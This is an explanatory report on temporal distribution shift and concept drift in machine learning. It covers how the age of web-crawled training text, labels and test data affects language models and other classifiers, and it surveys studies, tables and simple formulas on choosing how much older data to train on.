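# How the age of training data affects what a model learns: temporal distribution shift and concept drift

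## What does it mean for training data to be old or new?

Temporal distribution shift is a change over time in the distribution from which a machine-learning system's examples come, so that the data a model was trained on no longer match the data it is used on. It affects almost every model in practical use, because models are trained on past records and applied to later data, while slang, software libraries, tax rules and fraud tactics change. Researchers have worked on the problem since the 1980s, usually under the name "concept drift" and often with streams of data such as sensor readings or card transactions. With large language models, the problem now extends to text. Much of the text they learn from is years old before training begins, and some is more than a decade old.

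### Training, testing and loss

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs come close to the right ones on a set of examples. A spam filter learns from messages labeled "spam" or "not spam". A language model doesn't need labels. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains that it learns to give a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the tokens before it, so the right answer is already in the text. Pretraining, the long first phase of training a language model, mostly uses text from the web.

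Loss measures how wrong the model is. For a language model, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, takes the negative logarithm, and averages over the whole text. Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | tokens before it) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A 0.1 rise in loss raises perplexity by about 10%. Low perplexity shows that a text resembles what the model has learned, but not necessarily that the text is useful. *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's web report on how it built a training corpus, notes that choosing data by its perplexity under a model of "clean" text does not always improve results on the tasks people care about.

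A model can memorise its training examples, so a low loss on them proves little. Developers therefore hold some examples back to test generalisation, the ability to do well on examples that played no part in training. They usually do this by shuffling all the examples and setting aside a random share. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) point out in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* that this method assumes exchangeability, meaning that all the examples are independent draws from one distribution, so their order carries no information. If that holds, the held-out loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss in use. But shuffling discards the dates, so a model can get credit for predicting data from June after training on data from both May and July.

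The same authors describe an early mismatch unrelated to time. In a handwriting-recognition contest run by NIST, the US standards agency, Census workers wrote the training digits and high-school students wrote the official test digits. Systems with less than 1% error on held-out Census digits did much worse on the students' digits. Yann LeCun later rebuilt the data as MNIST by mixing both groups of writers into the training and test sets. Mixing can't fix a mismatch in time, because the future examples don't exist yet.

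Random splits mislead more in some cases than in others. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) uses one reading per second from a Canadian coast guard ship. Across ten random splits, the standard deviation of the test error stayed below 0.08 litres per hour for every model. A split by date reversed the ranking of the two families of models and produced a wide gap between training and test scores for the tree-based models. Each random split had put readings taken just before or after nearly every test reading into the training set, so the models only had to fill in gaps between conditions they had already seen. The effect was smaller and varied by test period in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use* (2026), a study of models that predict clicks. For one period, a random split raised AUC, the chance that a model ranks a clicked item above an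 unclicked one, by about 0.014 over a test on the nearest later data. For another, the difference was below 0.001 in either direction.

A forward test avoids the problem by using only test data produced after everything in the training set. The temporal gap is the date of the test data minus the date of the training data, so it is positive when the test data is newer. Performance tends to fall as the gap widens. But text from some years is harder to predict than text from others, so raw losses on different years are not directly comparable. Thomas and colleagues correct for this with the excess loss, which is a model's loss on a test year minus the loss of a model trained on that same year.

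### Two ways for the world to move

Write *x* for an input and *y* for the right output. The distribution of examples then splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) is the mix of inputs, and P(y | x) is the probability that each output is right for a given input. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) separates changes in the two. In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same, whereas in concept drift, P(y | x) changes. In practice, P(x) and P(y | x) often change together.

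A toy spam filter shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the filter can see only the topic of a message. Messages about cryptocurrency make up 10% of the mail, users consider 40% of them spam, and no other mail is spam. The filter does best by letting the cryptocurrency messages through, since each is more likely wanted than not, and it is wrong about 4% of all mail. Now suppose one of two things changes. Either cryptocurrency messages double their share of the mail while users still consider 40% of them spam, or their share stays the same but users now consider 80% of them spam.

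| | Share of mail on the topic | Chance that such a message is spam | Old filter's error | Best possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 40% | 4% | 4% |
| Covariate shift | 20% | 40% | 8% | 8% |
| Concept drift | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |

The old filter's error and the overall rate of spam double in both cases, so you can't tell from either figure which change took place. Retraining on new mail helps only with the concept drift, where the filter should now block the topic. Covariate shift can harm old models more than this. If the topic had been entirely new, the old filter would have had no sound estimate for it, even though nobody's idea of spam had changed.

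Researchers use these names loosely. According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a change in P(x) is called "virtual drift" or "data drift", and a change in P(y | x) is called "real drift" or sometimes just "concept drift". Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, prefer "covariate drift" and "class drift". Their example of class drift is a change in tax law, which changes the attributes of a compliant taxpayer. They and Lu and colleagues also use "concept drift" for any change in P(x, y). The narrow sense, a change in P(y | x), is more useful for judging old data because it identifies the case in which an old example teaches something that has become false.

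For a language model, *x* is the text so far and *y* is the next token. More writing about a new disease changes P(x). The correct continuation of "The latest version of the library is" changes every few months, which is concept drift. But one can also treat a whole document as a single unlabeled example, and then every change in the text is a change in P(x). Because both descriptions are legitimate, it is rarely clear which kind of shift caused a measured drop in a language model's performance.

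Drift also happens at different speeds. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, give the example of sudden drift when a sensor in a chemical plant is replaced by one with a different calibration. Their example of gradual drift is a reader whose interest moves from houses to holiday homes but who keeps going back to the old topic for a while. Webb and colleagues describe a steadier change, in which new types of fraud spread as more customers receive credit cards with radio chips. Recurring drift brings back an old state, as the seasons do, so last winter's data may suit this winter better than last month's data. Slow change can be hard to notice from one month to the next. Jain and Shenoy (2024), in *Learning the importance of training data under concept drift*, illustrate it with photographs of everyday objects such as cameras and computers, whose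 look changed markedly over ten years. They call this "slow concept drift", although in the narrow sense of concept drift most of it is covariate shift, because the objects look different but keep the same labels.

### Four clocks

So far, this report has assumed that each training example has one date, but an example can have several. Someone might have written a web page in 2012 and edited it in 2020, and a crawler might have copied it in 2024. Similarly, a programmer might have written a code file in 2015, a colleague might have changed one line of it last week, and a research group might have copied the repository yesterday.

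| Clock | The web page | The code file |
|---|---|---|
| Production date: when someone first wrote it | 2012 | 2015 |
| Change date: when someone last edited it | 2020 | last week |
| Collection date: when someone copied it into a corpus | 2024 | yesterday |
| Training position: how early or late in the run the model sees it | anywhere | anywhere |

"Recent data" is ambiguous unless you specify which date you mean. A page collected from the web in 2024 may consist mostly of text written in 2012, and a code file changed in the past month may have all but one of its lines dating from 2015. Data can also be old or new according to when the model sees it in training, but that order depends on the training run rather than the example. Developers usually shuffle their data, so text from 2012 may be among the last things the model sees.

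Corpora tend to record whichever date was easiest to collect. Each record in FineWeb, a large web corpus, includes the page's address and crawl date but not the date the page was written. Thomas and colleagues therefore sort web text by crawl year. For each of their twelve test sets, they had to choose which date to use. They date scientific papers on arXiv by the latest update in the site's records, not by first submission, so a 2009 paper revised in 2019 counts as 2019. For software vulnerabilities, they use the publication date and ignore later modifications.

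Labels also have dates. The patents in the same study were granted between 2006 and 2024, but their categories come from a database release at the end of that period, so a patent from 2006 pairs old text with a recent label. A test on these patents can show how the language of patents has changed, but it hides most changes in how examiners classify the same invention.

### Where the text comes from

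Much of the evidence on language models rests on Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away. It now publishes a snapshot about once a month, and it puts the one for November 2026 at 2.2 billion pages. The snapshots have names like 2019-18, for the eighteenth week of 2019. Sebastian Nagel, an engineer there, described them in a talk as "sample crawls, not a comprehensive crawl" and counted 240 billion captures of 70 billion distinct addresses, more than three per address on average (Nagel, 2023, in *Common Crawl*).

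A new web snapshot includes many pages from addresses the crawler has visited before. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) gives a total of 2.14 billion pages, of which 0.7 billion came from addresses the crawler had never visited. The other two thirds came from return visits, and those pages may or may not have changed. A new address can also hold old text.

Raw snapshots contain a lot of menus, advertising and gibberish, so developers filter them before training, and the filtering differs between datasets. C4, from 2019, holds about 175 billion tokens from a single snapshot, 2019-18. Its filters removed every line without a final punctuation mark, among other things. FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots, and FineWeb-Edu is the 1.3 trillion of those that a classifier rated as highly educational. DCLM-Baseline draws on crawls from 2013 to 2022. Nemotron-CC,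 which covers 2013 to 2024, sorts its documents into quality tiers and adds synthetic text.

These recipes make it necessary to separate two effects. The recency effect is the change in a model caused by the date of its training data when sources, filters and amount stay the same. The corpus-selection effect is the change caused by which sources and examples entered the corpus, whatever their date. People easily confuse the two because a newer corpus nearly always differs from an older one in selection as well as date, since the crawler has visited different sites and the filters have kept a different share of what it found. Simply comparing models trained on the two corpora therefore can't show how much of the difference each effect caused.

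When Penedo and colleagues were building FineWeb, they at first removed near-duplicate documents across all the snapshots together. They started from the newest, 2023-50, and worked backwards, deleting any document that matched one in a snapshot they had already processed. This removed as much as 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. They then trained one model on the remaining tenth of snapshot 2013-48 and another on the text deleted from it, after removing the duplicates within that text. The model trained on the deleted text performed better. When they looked at the remaining text, they found more advertisements, lists of keywords and bad formatting.

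The likely reason is that good pages stay online, so a good page from 2013 turned up again in later crawls. The procedure kept the later copy and deleted the early one, and what remained under 2013 was largely material that no later crawl had found. A comparison of the 2013 and 2023 slices of that corpus would have suggested that the web of 2013 was poor training text, when much of the difference came from deleting the earlier copies. The team switched to removing duplicates within each snapshot separately, which restored the quality but means that one unchanged page can now appear in FineWeb many times, each time with a different date.

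## How much does performance fall as training and test data move apart in time?

To measure how much performance falls with a temporal gap, researchers usually split a dataset by date, train one model on each period and test every model on every period. The scores form a matrix with one row per training date and one column per test date. The small example below comes from *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* by Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), who trained GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, to tell from a single tweet whether a US politician was a Republican or a Democrat. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

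| | Tested on 2015 tweets | Tested on 2020 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2015 tweets | 91.4 | 48.4 |
| Trained on 2020 tweets | 45.8 | 78.0 |

On the diagonal, the training and test data come from the same year. The upper right triangle (here a single cell) shows how older models do on newer data (forward tests), and the lower left triangle shows how newer models do on older data (backward tests).

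Comparing scores within a column is safest because the test set stays the same. On the 2020 tweets, the model trained on 2015 data scored 29.6 points below the model trained on 2020 data. The fall along the top row is larger, at 43 points, but 13.4 of those points have little to do with the model's age, because the 2020 tweets were that much harder even for a model trained on 2020 tweets. For language models, the excess loss L(s,t) − L(t,t) makes the same correction, where s is the training year and t the test year, so each column's diagonal cell in the matrix becomes zero.

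### One model for each year of the web

In October 2026, Thomas and colleagues filled in such a matrix for pretraining on web text. They pretrained 35 models from scratch, one on each crawl year from 2013 onwards in each of FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC. Each model had 411 million parameters and was trained on about 8.2 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computing. The number of training steps, the learning rates and the random seed were the same for every model, so only the text changed. Each test used about 67 million tokens.

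In all three corpora, excess loss was smallest when the training and test years were adjacent and grew smoothly with the number of years between them, with no abrupt break at any particular year. For a given pair of years, excess loss was higher when the model was trained on the earlier year and tested on the later one than when the years were swapped. A later crawl still contains many old pages, though, so it isn't clear how much of this asymmetry is due to time.

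The strongest part of this evidence is its consistency across three corpora with quite different filters. The paper shows the size of the decline in heatmaps and curves but gives no rate per year, so it establishes the shape of the decline better than its practical importance. The experiments used only one random seed, so small differences between neighbouring heatmap cells are unreliable. Some pages also recur unchanged from crawl to crawl, which may inflate the scores of models trained on years near the test year. For example, the same page could be in the training data for 2018 and the test data for 2019.

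### Text written after the cutoff

Developers rarely train on a single year of data. They usually add new data to old, and an earlier DeepMind experiment comes closer to that practice. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) trained pairs of models with 287 million parameters each. The "time-stratified" model in each pair learned from all the documents dated up to September 2017. The "control" model learned from the same amount of text, taken from the most recent documents available, including some from 2018 and 2019. Both then had to predict the same 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019, none of which was in either training set. The table gives the perplexities for two collections of news and one of scientific abstracts.

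| Corpus | Share of the control's training data from 2018–19 | Control | Time-stratified | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| CustomNews | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| arXiv abstracts | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

These increases amount to between 0.06 and 0.15 in loss. The stale model fell furthest behind on CustomNews, where the control had by far the largest share of text from the test period, so the percentages depend on how much recent text the control received, not just on the two-year gap. The trend over time is easier to interpret. On all three corpora, the stale model's disadvantage grew from the start of 2018 to the end of 2019. To test longer gaps, Lazaridou and colleagues moved the end of the training period back in six-month steps as far as September 2012, without changing the amount of text, and perplexity kept rising. They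 found the same pattern on five earlier test windows and in German news, where the stale model's perplexity was 15% higher.

Performance fell fastest on names and numbers, and faster on articles about politics and sport than on articles about lifestyle. The team also picked out 287 "emerging new words", such as "Novichok" and "Ardern", which were common in the test documents but missing from the training data or at least five times rarer there. The stale model's perplexity on these words was about 110, against 22 overall. It was about 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document. The second time, it was 76 if the first use was still within the text the model could see, because the model could copy the word, and above 2,700 if it was not.

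The same ability to copy explains why performance falls much less on some tasks than on others. When Lazaridou and colleagues asked models who held various government posts in 2019, accuracy was substantially lower for models whose pretraining data ended earlier. But when they supplied a news article with each question, a model trained on text up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well on questions from 2009 as one trained on text up to the end of 2009. This comparison covers only a one-year gap, so it doesn't rule out a loss over longer periods.

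### Old labels

Many systems fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on labeled examples of a particular task. Luu and colleagues measured the effect of the labels' age on eight tasks drawn from tweets, scientific papers, news and restaurant reviews. Within each task, they used the same amount of training data from each period, so the models differed only in the date of their examples.

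To turn each matrix into one number, they defined a temporal degradation score. Let S(s→t) be the score of a model fine-tuned on period s and tested on period t. Then

D(s→t) = −( S(s→t) − S(t→t) ) · sign(s − t)

The sign makes the difference negative when the training data is older than the test data and positive when it is newer. If performance falls steadily in both directions, the plotted differences lie on a rising line through zero, and the slope of the best-fitting line is the number of performance points lost per year of gap. The final score averages these slopes over all the test periods. Because one line covers both directions, the score can't show whether performance falls more when the training data is older than the test data or when it is newer.

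The loss for each year between training and test data ranged from 0.26 points for predicting a review's star rating to 7.72 for identifying a politician's party. Identifying whether an article came from Fox News, the *New York Times* or the *Washington Post* lost 5.46 points per year. A summarisation task lost 1.38 points of Rouge-L per year, more than the gap between the three best systems on the summarisation leaderboard, which were within one point of each other.

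Part of the steep drop in performance on politicians' tweets comes from label shift, a change over time in how common each label is. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A model that leaned towards "Republican" in doubtful cases would therefore have been right more often in 2015 than in 2020. Label shift can't explain every decline, because the publisher task had equal numbers of articles from each of the three outlets in every period and still had the second-steepest decline.

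*Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (Agarwal and Nenkova, 2021) separates the question of whether a fixed model gets worse over time (deterioration) from the question of whether a newer model would do better on the same test (adaptation). The answers can differ. On the paper's first task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in tweets, a version of RoBERTa, a pretrained model from 2019, was fine-tuned on 2014 tweets. It scored 67.5 on tweets from 2015 and 77.8 on tweets from 2019, so it appeared to improve with age. But a version fine-tuned on 2018 tweets scored 80.0 on the same 2019 tweets. The 2019 tweets were easier, which hid the performance lost by training on older labels.

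In one study, newer labels improved scores on all four tasks, although the gain was almost nothing for restoring capital letters to lowercase text. The loss was clear in sorting *New York Times* articles by section, where RoBERTa's score fell from 84.2 to 78.2 over the years, and retraining on the most recent labels raised the lower score to 86.6. Pretraining reduced the effect. On the same task, training on newer labels instead of the oldest raised scores by an average of 16.7 points for models without pretraining and 5.8 points for RoBERTa.

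RoBERTa's pretraining text ran into 2019, however, so it overlapped with every period in the tests. Agarwal and Nenkova doubted that this overlap explained their results, because RoBERTa still lost accuracy on newspaper sections. They noted that answering the question clearly would require pretraining the same model on corpora from different dates.

### Old pretraining text under new labels

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the web corpus C4 four times, leaving out everything crawled after 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, and pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version. They then fine-tuned every model on every training period of five of the tasks from Luu and colleagues and tested it on every test period. The experiment varied the dates of the pretraining text, the labels and the test data separately. Because all four models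 received the same labels, any difference between them had to come from pretraining.

Performance fell by an average of 2.84 points for each year between the labels and the test data, and by 0.41 points for each year between the pretraining and test data. The label effect was therefore about seven times as large, although the two were nearly equal (0.24 and 0.23) on the task of predicting whether a paper had appeared at the AI conference AAAI or at ICML. The pretraining effect was statistically significant on all five tasks and largest for news, at 0.73 points for summaries and 0.59 for publishers. At 0.41 points a year, the nine years between the oldest and newest versions of C4 would make a difference of a little under four points.

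Fine-tuning on labels from the right period did not remove this difference. As in the later web experiment, performance fell more steeply when the test data was newer than the pretraining data, but it also fell when the test data was older. Models pretrained on data up to 2022 did worse on tests from the Obama years than earlier models did. A benchmark can therefore understate the ability of a model pretrained on older or newer data.

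When Longpre and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of only 20 million parameters, the pretraining effect almost vanished, at 0.08 points per year. They suggested that small models may lack the capacity to detect subtle signs of a text's date. Other results on model size are mixed. When Lazaridou and colleagues enlarged their stale model by 60%, its perplexity fell by 5.5% but still rose just as fast over time, and by late 2019 the smaller, up-to-date model had overtaken it. The date of the labels affected larger models less in Agarwal and Nenkova's experiments, but slightly more in those of Longpre and colleagues. None of these studies found that making a model larger stops its performance from declining over time.

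### When newer text adds little

If old pretraining text lowers a model's accuracy, newer text should help. Luu and colleagues tested this by continuing GPT-2's pretraining on unlabeled text of the same kind as the task, such as tweets for the Twitter tasks, from either the earliest or the latest period. The table shows their results for the hardest forward test, with labels from the earliest period and test data from the latest. The last column shows results with new labels in place of the old ones and no added text.

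| Task | Old labels, no extra text | Old labels, extra old text | Old labels, extra new text | New labels, no extra text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's party | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.8 | 78.0 |
| Type of name in a tweet | 68.9 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 74.6 |
| Type of scientific term | 57.2 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 72.5 |
| AI conference (AAAI or ICML) | 72.0 | 68.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| Framing of a news story | 26.0 | 31.8 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
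| News publisher | 52.4 | 54.0 | 53.5 | 88.2 |
| News summary (Rouge-L) | 29.0 | 29.1 | 28.9 | 31.8 |
| Review rating | 58.3 | 60.1 | 62.3 | 58.3 |

Newer text gave higher scores than older text on four tasks and lower scores on the other four. On the scientific terms task, either kind of text added more than nine points, so the gain came almost entirely from having more scientific text, not newer text. On most tasks, new labels raised scores much more than new text did. The conference task was the exception, with newer text adding 17 points, but its scores were erratic. Adding the newest text to the newest labels lowered the score from 85.0 to 79.4.

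Röttger and Pierrehumbert had reached a similar conclusion in 2021 with a classification task on Reddit posts. According to Agarwal and Nenkova, the 2021 study found that a language model's perplexity could change a lot while performance on the task changed little, and that matching the subject matter helped more than matching the date.

Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, extended the comparison to ten pretrained models and five Twitter tasks. They fine-tuned each model twice, once on tweets from before the test period and once on an equally large sample that included tweets from the test period. Using only the older tweets lowered scores by 4.5 points on detecting hate speech, 2.4 on finding names, 1.7 on deciding which person or thing a name refers to and 0.8 on topics, but did not lower them on sentiment. Models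 pretrained on tweets from the test period gained about as much from up-to-date labels as the other models on the two tasks involving names (3.5% against 3.8%, and 2.1% against 1.9%) and more on topics (2.0% against 0.6%). They should have gained less if newer pretraining text could make up for old labels.

Those findings are compatible with an effect of 0.41 points a year. At that rate, newer pretraining text would add about two points over the five or six years between periods in most of the table above, and differences between tasks are much larger. Over the gaps in the Twitter study, most of which were under a year, it would add less than half a point. The ten models also differed in size and in the type of text they were trained on, which makes such a small effect hard to detect.

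The amount of new text also differed. Luu and colleagues added at most 330 million tokens to an already pretrained model, whereas Longpre and colleagues replaced the whole corpus. The result also depends on the measure, because perplexity counts every token, including unfamiliar names, while a classifier can often identify a tweet's topic or mood without recognizing the people in it.

Label shift also lowers performance, and new pretraining text can't fix it. When Ushio and Camacho-Collados gave both hate-speech training sets the same proportion of hateful tweets, the advantage of up-to-date labels fell from 5.2% to 3.1%. The length of the time gap is also a poor predictor of the loss. The hate-speech test tweets came from eleven days in March 2015, immediately after the last training tweets, yet this task had the biggest drop of the five. Many of the tweets were about contestants on *My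 Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking programme then on air. In the sentiment task, the first test tweets came at least a year after the last training tweets, and performance did not fall.

### Do some kinds of model age faster?

Wild-Time, a benchmark that Yao, Choi and colleagues published in 2022, combines several kinds of dated data, including images. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) cites the benchmark's performance drop of roughly 20% on sorting arXiv papers by subject, which methods designed for changing data did little to reduce. Holzinger and Colletti therefore compared a wide range of neural network architectures on three datasets: American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023 and arXiv papers from 2000 to 2025.

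Unlike Thomas and colleagues, they trained each model on everything up to its cutoff. Each model has therefore already trained on the years in the matrix's triangle of earlier test periods, so only the forward triangle measures performance across a time gap. They define decay as the average score on the diagonal minus the average score in the forward triangle.

On the portraits, where the task was to tell whether a student was male or female, convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns, were the most accurate within the training period. The best of them reached about 92.8% but lost almost 14 points on later years. The smallest multilayer perceptron, a simpler network that treats the picture as a flat list of pixels, started at 69.3% and lost only 7.1 points. Encoders pretrained on other images, with only a final layer trained on the portraits, lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points.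 Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the details that best separate the classes in one era, such as hairstyles, are also the first to change.

Guessing gets half of these portraits right, so the perceptron, which started at 69.3%, had much less accuracy to lose. As a share of accuracy above chance, the convolutional network lost about 32% and the perceptron about 37%. The convolutional network was also more accurate on future years, at 79% against about 62%, although all the models had similar accuracy, close to chance, at the widest gaps. Another weakness of decay is that it compares scores from different test years, so it doesn't remove differences in difficulty as the excess loss does.

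The results were similar on Amazon reviews, where the task was to predict the star rating. The models that read the words in order fitted the training years best and then deteriorated fastest. On arXiv, most models lost similar amounts, between 2.7 and 3.4 points, probably because they all relied on the same pretrained representation of the text, which already captured a paper's topic. The rankings changed between datasets. DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained encoder, was the steadiest model on the Amazon reviews but lost 6.5 points on arXiv, about twice as much as most of the others.

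## Why does older data sometimes help and sometimes mislead?

Models lose accuracy as their training data ages, but there is usually little new data, and a model trained on few examples learns accidents of the sample along with the real pattern. Adding older examples reduces the resulting error, which statisticians call variance. Under concept drift, older examples also add bias, a consistent error in one direction, because the model learns a rule from them that no longer holds.

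### The trade-off in the simplest case

Suppose the average of a quantity rises by δ every period, and you have *m* measurements from each period, with variance σ² around that period's average. You predict the next period's average by taking the mean of all measurements from the last *k* periods.

The scatter gives this estimate a variance of σ²/(km), which shrinks as the window gets longer. The estimate also lags behind. The newest measurements are one period behind the target and the oldest are *k* periods behind, so the average lag is (k+1)/2 periods and the estimate is too low by δ(k+1)/2. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias:

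error = σ²/(km) + δ²(k+1)²/4

Setting the derivative with respect to *k* to zero gives the best window:

k²(k+1) = 2σ²/(mδ²)

The table shows the error for σ² = 1 and m = 10.

| Window (periods) | No drift | δ = 0.02 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0.1004 | 0.1100 |
| 2 | 0.0500 | 0.0509 | 0.0725 |
| 3 | 0.0333 | 0.0349 | 0.0733 |
| 8 | 0.0125 | 0.0206 | 0.2150 |
| 10 | 0.0100 | 0.0221 | 0.3125 |
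| 20 | 0.0050 | 0.0491 | 1.1075 |

Without drift, more history always helps. With drift of δ = 0.1, the best window is two periods, and a window of ten has more than four times the error. With δ = 0.02, the best window is eight periods, but the choice doesn't have to be exact, since a window of ten has only about 7% more error.

The best window also depends on how much data each period supplies. With 100 measurements per period instead of 10, the best window for δ = 0.02 falls from eight periods to three, because a few periods already remove most of the variance. The direction of the drift matters too. If every step has the same size but a random direction, the steps partly cancel, and the expected squared bias is δ²(k+1)(2k+1)/(6k). With 10 measurements per period, the best window for δ = 0.1 then grows from two periods to six.

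A flexible model needs more data than a simple average does, so it tends to need a longer training window, which includes more outdated data. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, prove a three-part limit on prediction error. The first part is the error that even the best model of the chosen type would make. The second is the uncertainty from a finite sample, which rises with the model's flexibility and falls with the length of the window. The third is the largest difference between the present and any period in the window.

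In monthly forecasts of the returns on 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016, a linear model trained on the latest 64 months beat a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on the full history in more than half of the industries during the period's three recessions. That comparison changes both the model and the training window, so it doesn't isolate the effect of older data. But in several other years, including 1994, 1996 and 2003, a random forest trained on the latest 64 months also beat one trained on the full history in at least half of the industries.

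### Why covariate shift does less harm

Under pure covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes over time but the right output for each input does not, so old examples are still correct. For example, builders may put up mostly small flats one year and mostly large ones in another, while price depends on size in the same way in both years. The old sales then add no bias, provided the model can represent the true relation between size and price.

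Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a strong version of this for maximum likelihood, the ordinary method of choosing the parameters that make the observed outputs most probable. If the family of models contains the true rule and the sample is large enough, maximum likelihood on the old data alone does as well as any method can, up to a constant factor. Its error is proportional to Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹)/n, where *n* is the number of old examples and the matrices I_S and I_T measure how much the old and new inputs, respectively, reveal about each parameter. The error is large when predictions on the new inputs depend on something that hardly varied in the old ones.

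Older data can mislead a model that can't represent the true rule, even when every old example is still correct. Suppose the right output is the square of the input, and the model can draw only straight lines. If the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is x − 1/6. If the new inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best line is 3x − 13/6. At x = 2, where the right answer is 4, the old line gives 1.83 and the new one 3.83. The old line does worse because it was fitted to a range that the new inputs fall outside.

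The usual remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each old example by how much more common its input is now than it was then. Ge and colleagues show that weighting is the best possible method in certain worst cases where the model can't represent the true rule, as long as these ratios have an upper limit. Weighting can't correct the straight line above, because no old input was greater than 1. When the model can represent the true rule, training without weights needs fewer examples.

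Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to come close to containing the true rule. That makes covariate shift less worrying but not harmless, since a model that can represent a rule may not have seen enough examples to learn it everywhere. Capponi and colleagues point out that with many input variables, the combinations that occur now may be rare in the old data, and errors on them can be large even if the rule has not changed. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) reports that researchers had not yet systematically studied highly flexible models that still fail to contain the true rule.

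### A simulation and 23 colleges

Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When the Past Misleads*, compared the two kinds of shift using artificial data, so they knew the true rule. They generated 50 periods of 5,000 records, each with 19 features and a yes-or-no outcome. They produced the outcomes with a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. They trained a model of the same type, so it could represent the true rule of any single period. They always tested it on data from the latest period, while extending the training window further and further back.

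Without any shift, AUC rose slightly and then levelled off as the training window grew, as expected when a single period already supplies 5,000 records for 19 features. AUC also stayed level under covariate shift alone. When the weights in the true rule changed gradually, AUC held steady at first and then declined. It also declined when both shifts occurred together, but less.

Results on real records were less clear. Yao and colleagues used data on 1.3 million first-time students who entered 23 community colleges in a southern US state between 2010 and 2021, and predicted which students would return the following autumn. For each college, they trained on progressively longer windows ending in 2020 and tested on the 2021 students. At some colleges, older data made little difference, and at others it brought a small, steady gain. At the rest, AUC rose and then fell as the window grew, as the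 formula predicts for a drifting rule.

Across all the colleges, neither kind of shift had a significant relationship with performance. Yao and colleagues then split the training sets into thirds by size and found a clear negative effect of concept drift in the largest third. This fits the trade-off, because in a small training set the benefit of extra data can hide the bias. But they made the split after finding no overall effect, and they estimated concept drift by comparing the outcomes of similar students, which can't fully separate it from covariate shift. The evidence that concept drift caused the declines is therefore weaker than in the simulation. All the tests also used one year, 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic.

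Old data can also affect groups of people unequally. In another simulation, a single model served two groups, and the true rule drifted for only one of them. Older data pulled the model towards the rule that still held for the stable group, so as the training window grew, AUC rose for that group and fell for the drifting one, widening the gap between them. When only the mix of inputs drifted in one group, the gap stayed the same. With two demographic attributes, such as sex and ethnicity, drift in the same direction could narrow the disparities for people in both affected groups, and drift in opposite directions could widen them.

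In the college data, no group did consistently worse than the others. Differences between groups in concept drift predicted differences in AUC (p = 0.002), but differences in covariate shift did not (p = 0.916). So a long window that raises average accuracy can still lower accuracy for the group with the most concept drift.

### Choosing the window from the data

In practice, nobody knows δ in advance. Theorists in the 1990s instead assumed a known upper limit Δ on how much the distribution can change from one example to the next. They found that the best window for a classifier is proportional to (ν/Δ²)^(1/3) and the extra error is proportional to (νΔ)^(1/3), where ν is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. The same cube root appears in the formula for the moving average, where k²(k+1) is roughly k³. If drift becomes eight times slower, the best window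 becomes four times longer, but the extra error only halves.

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, removed the need to know the size of the drift, Δ. Their algorithm starts with a window containing only the latest example. It compares each model's average loss on the latest *r* examples with its average loss on the latest 2*r*, and takes the largest difference across the model family. If chance could explain a difference of that size, the algorithm doubles the window and repeats the comparison. Otherwise it stops and keeps the latest *r* examples.

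With high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best bound that any single window could give, apart from a very small logarithmic term. If there was no drift, the algorithm does almost as well as one that uses all the data. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that for any algorithm there is some pattern of drift on which it can't do substantially better than this. The guarantee assumes that the examples are independent and that one knows how fast chance error shrinks with sample size. The algorithm must also compute the largest difference over the whole family of models, which is hard for many families.

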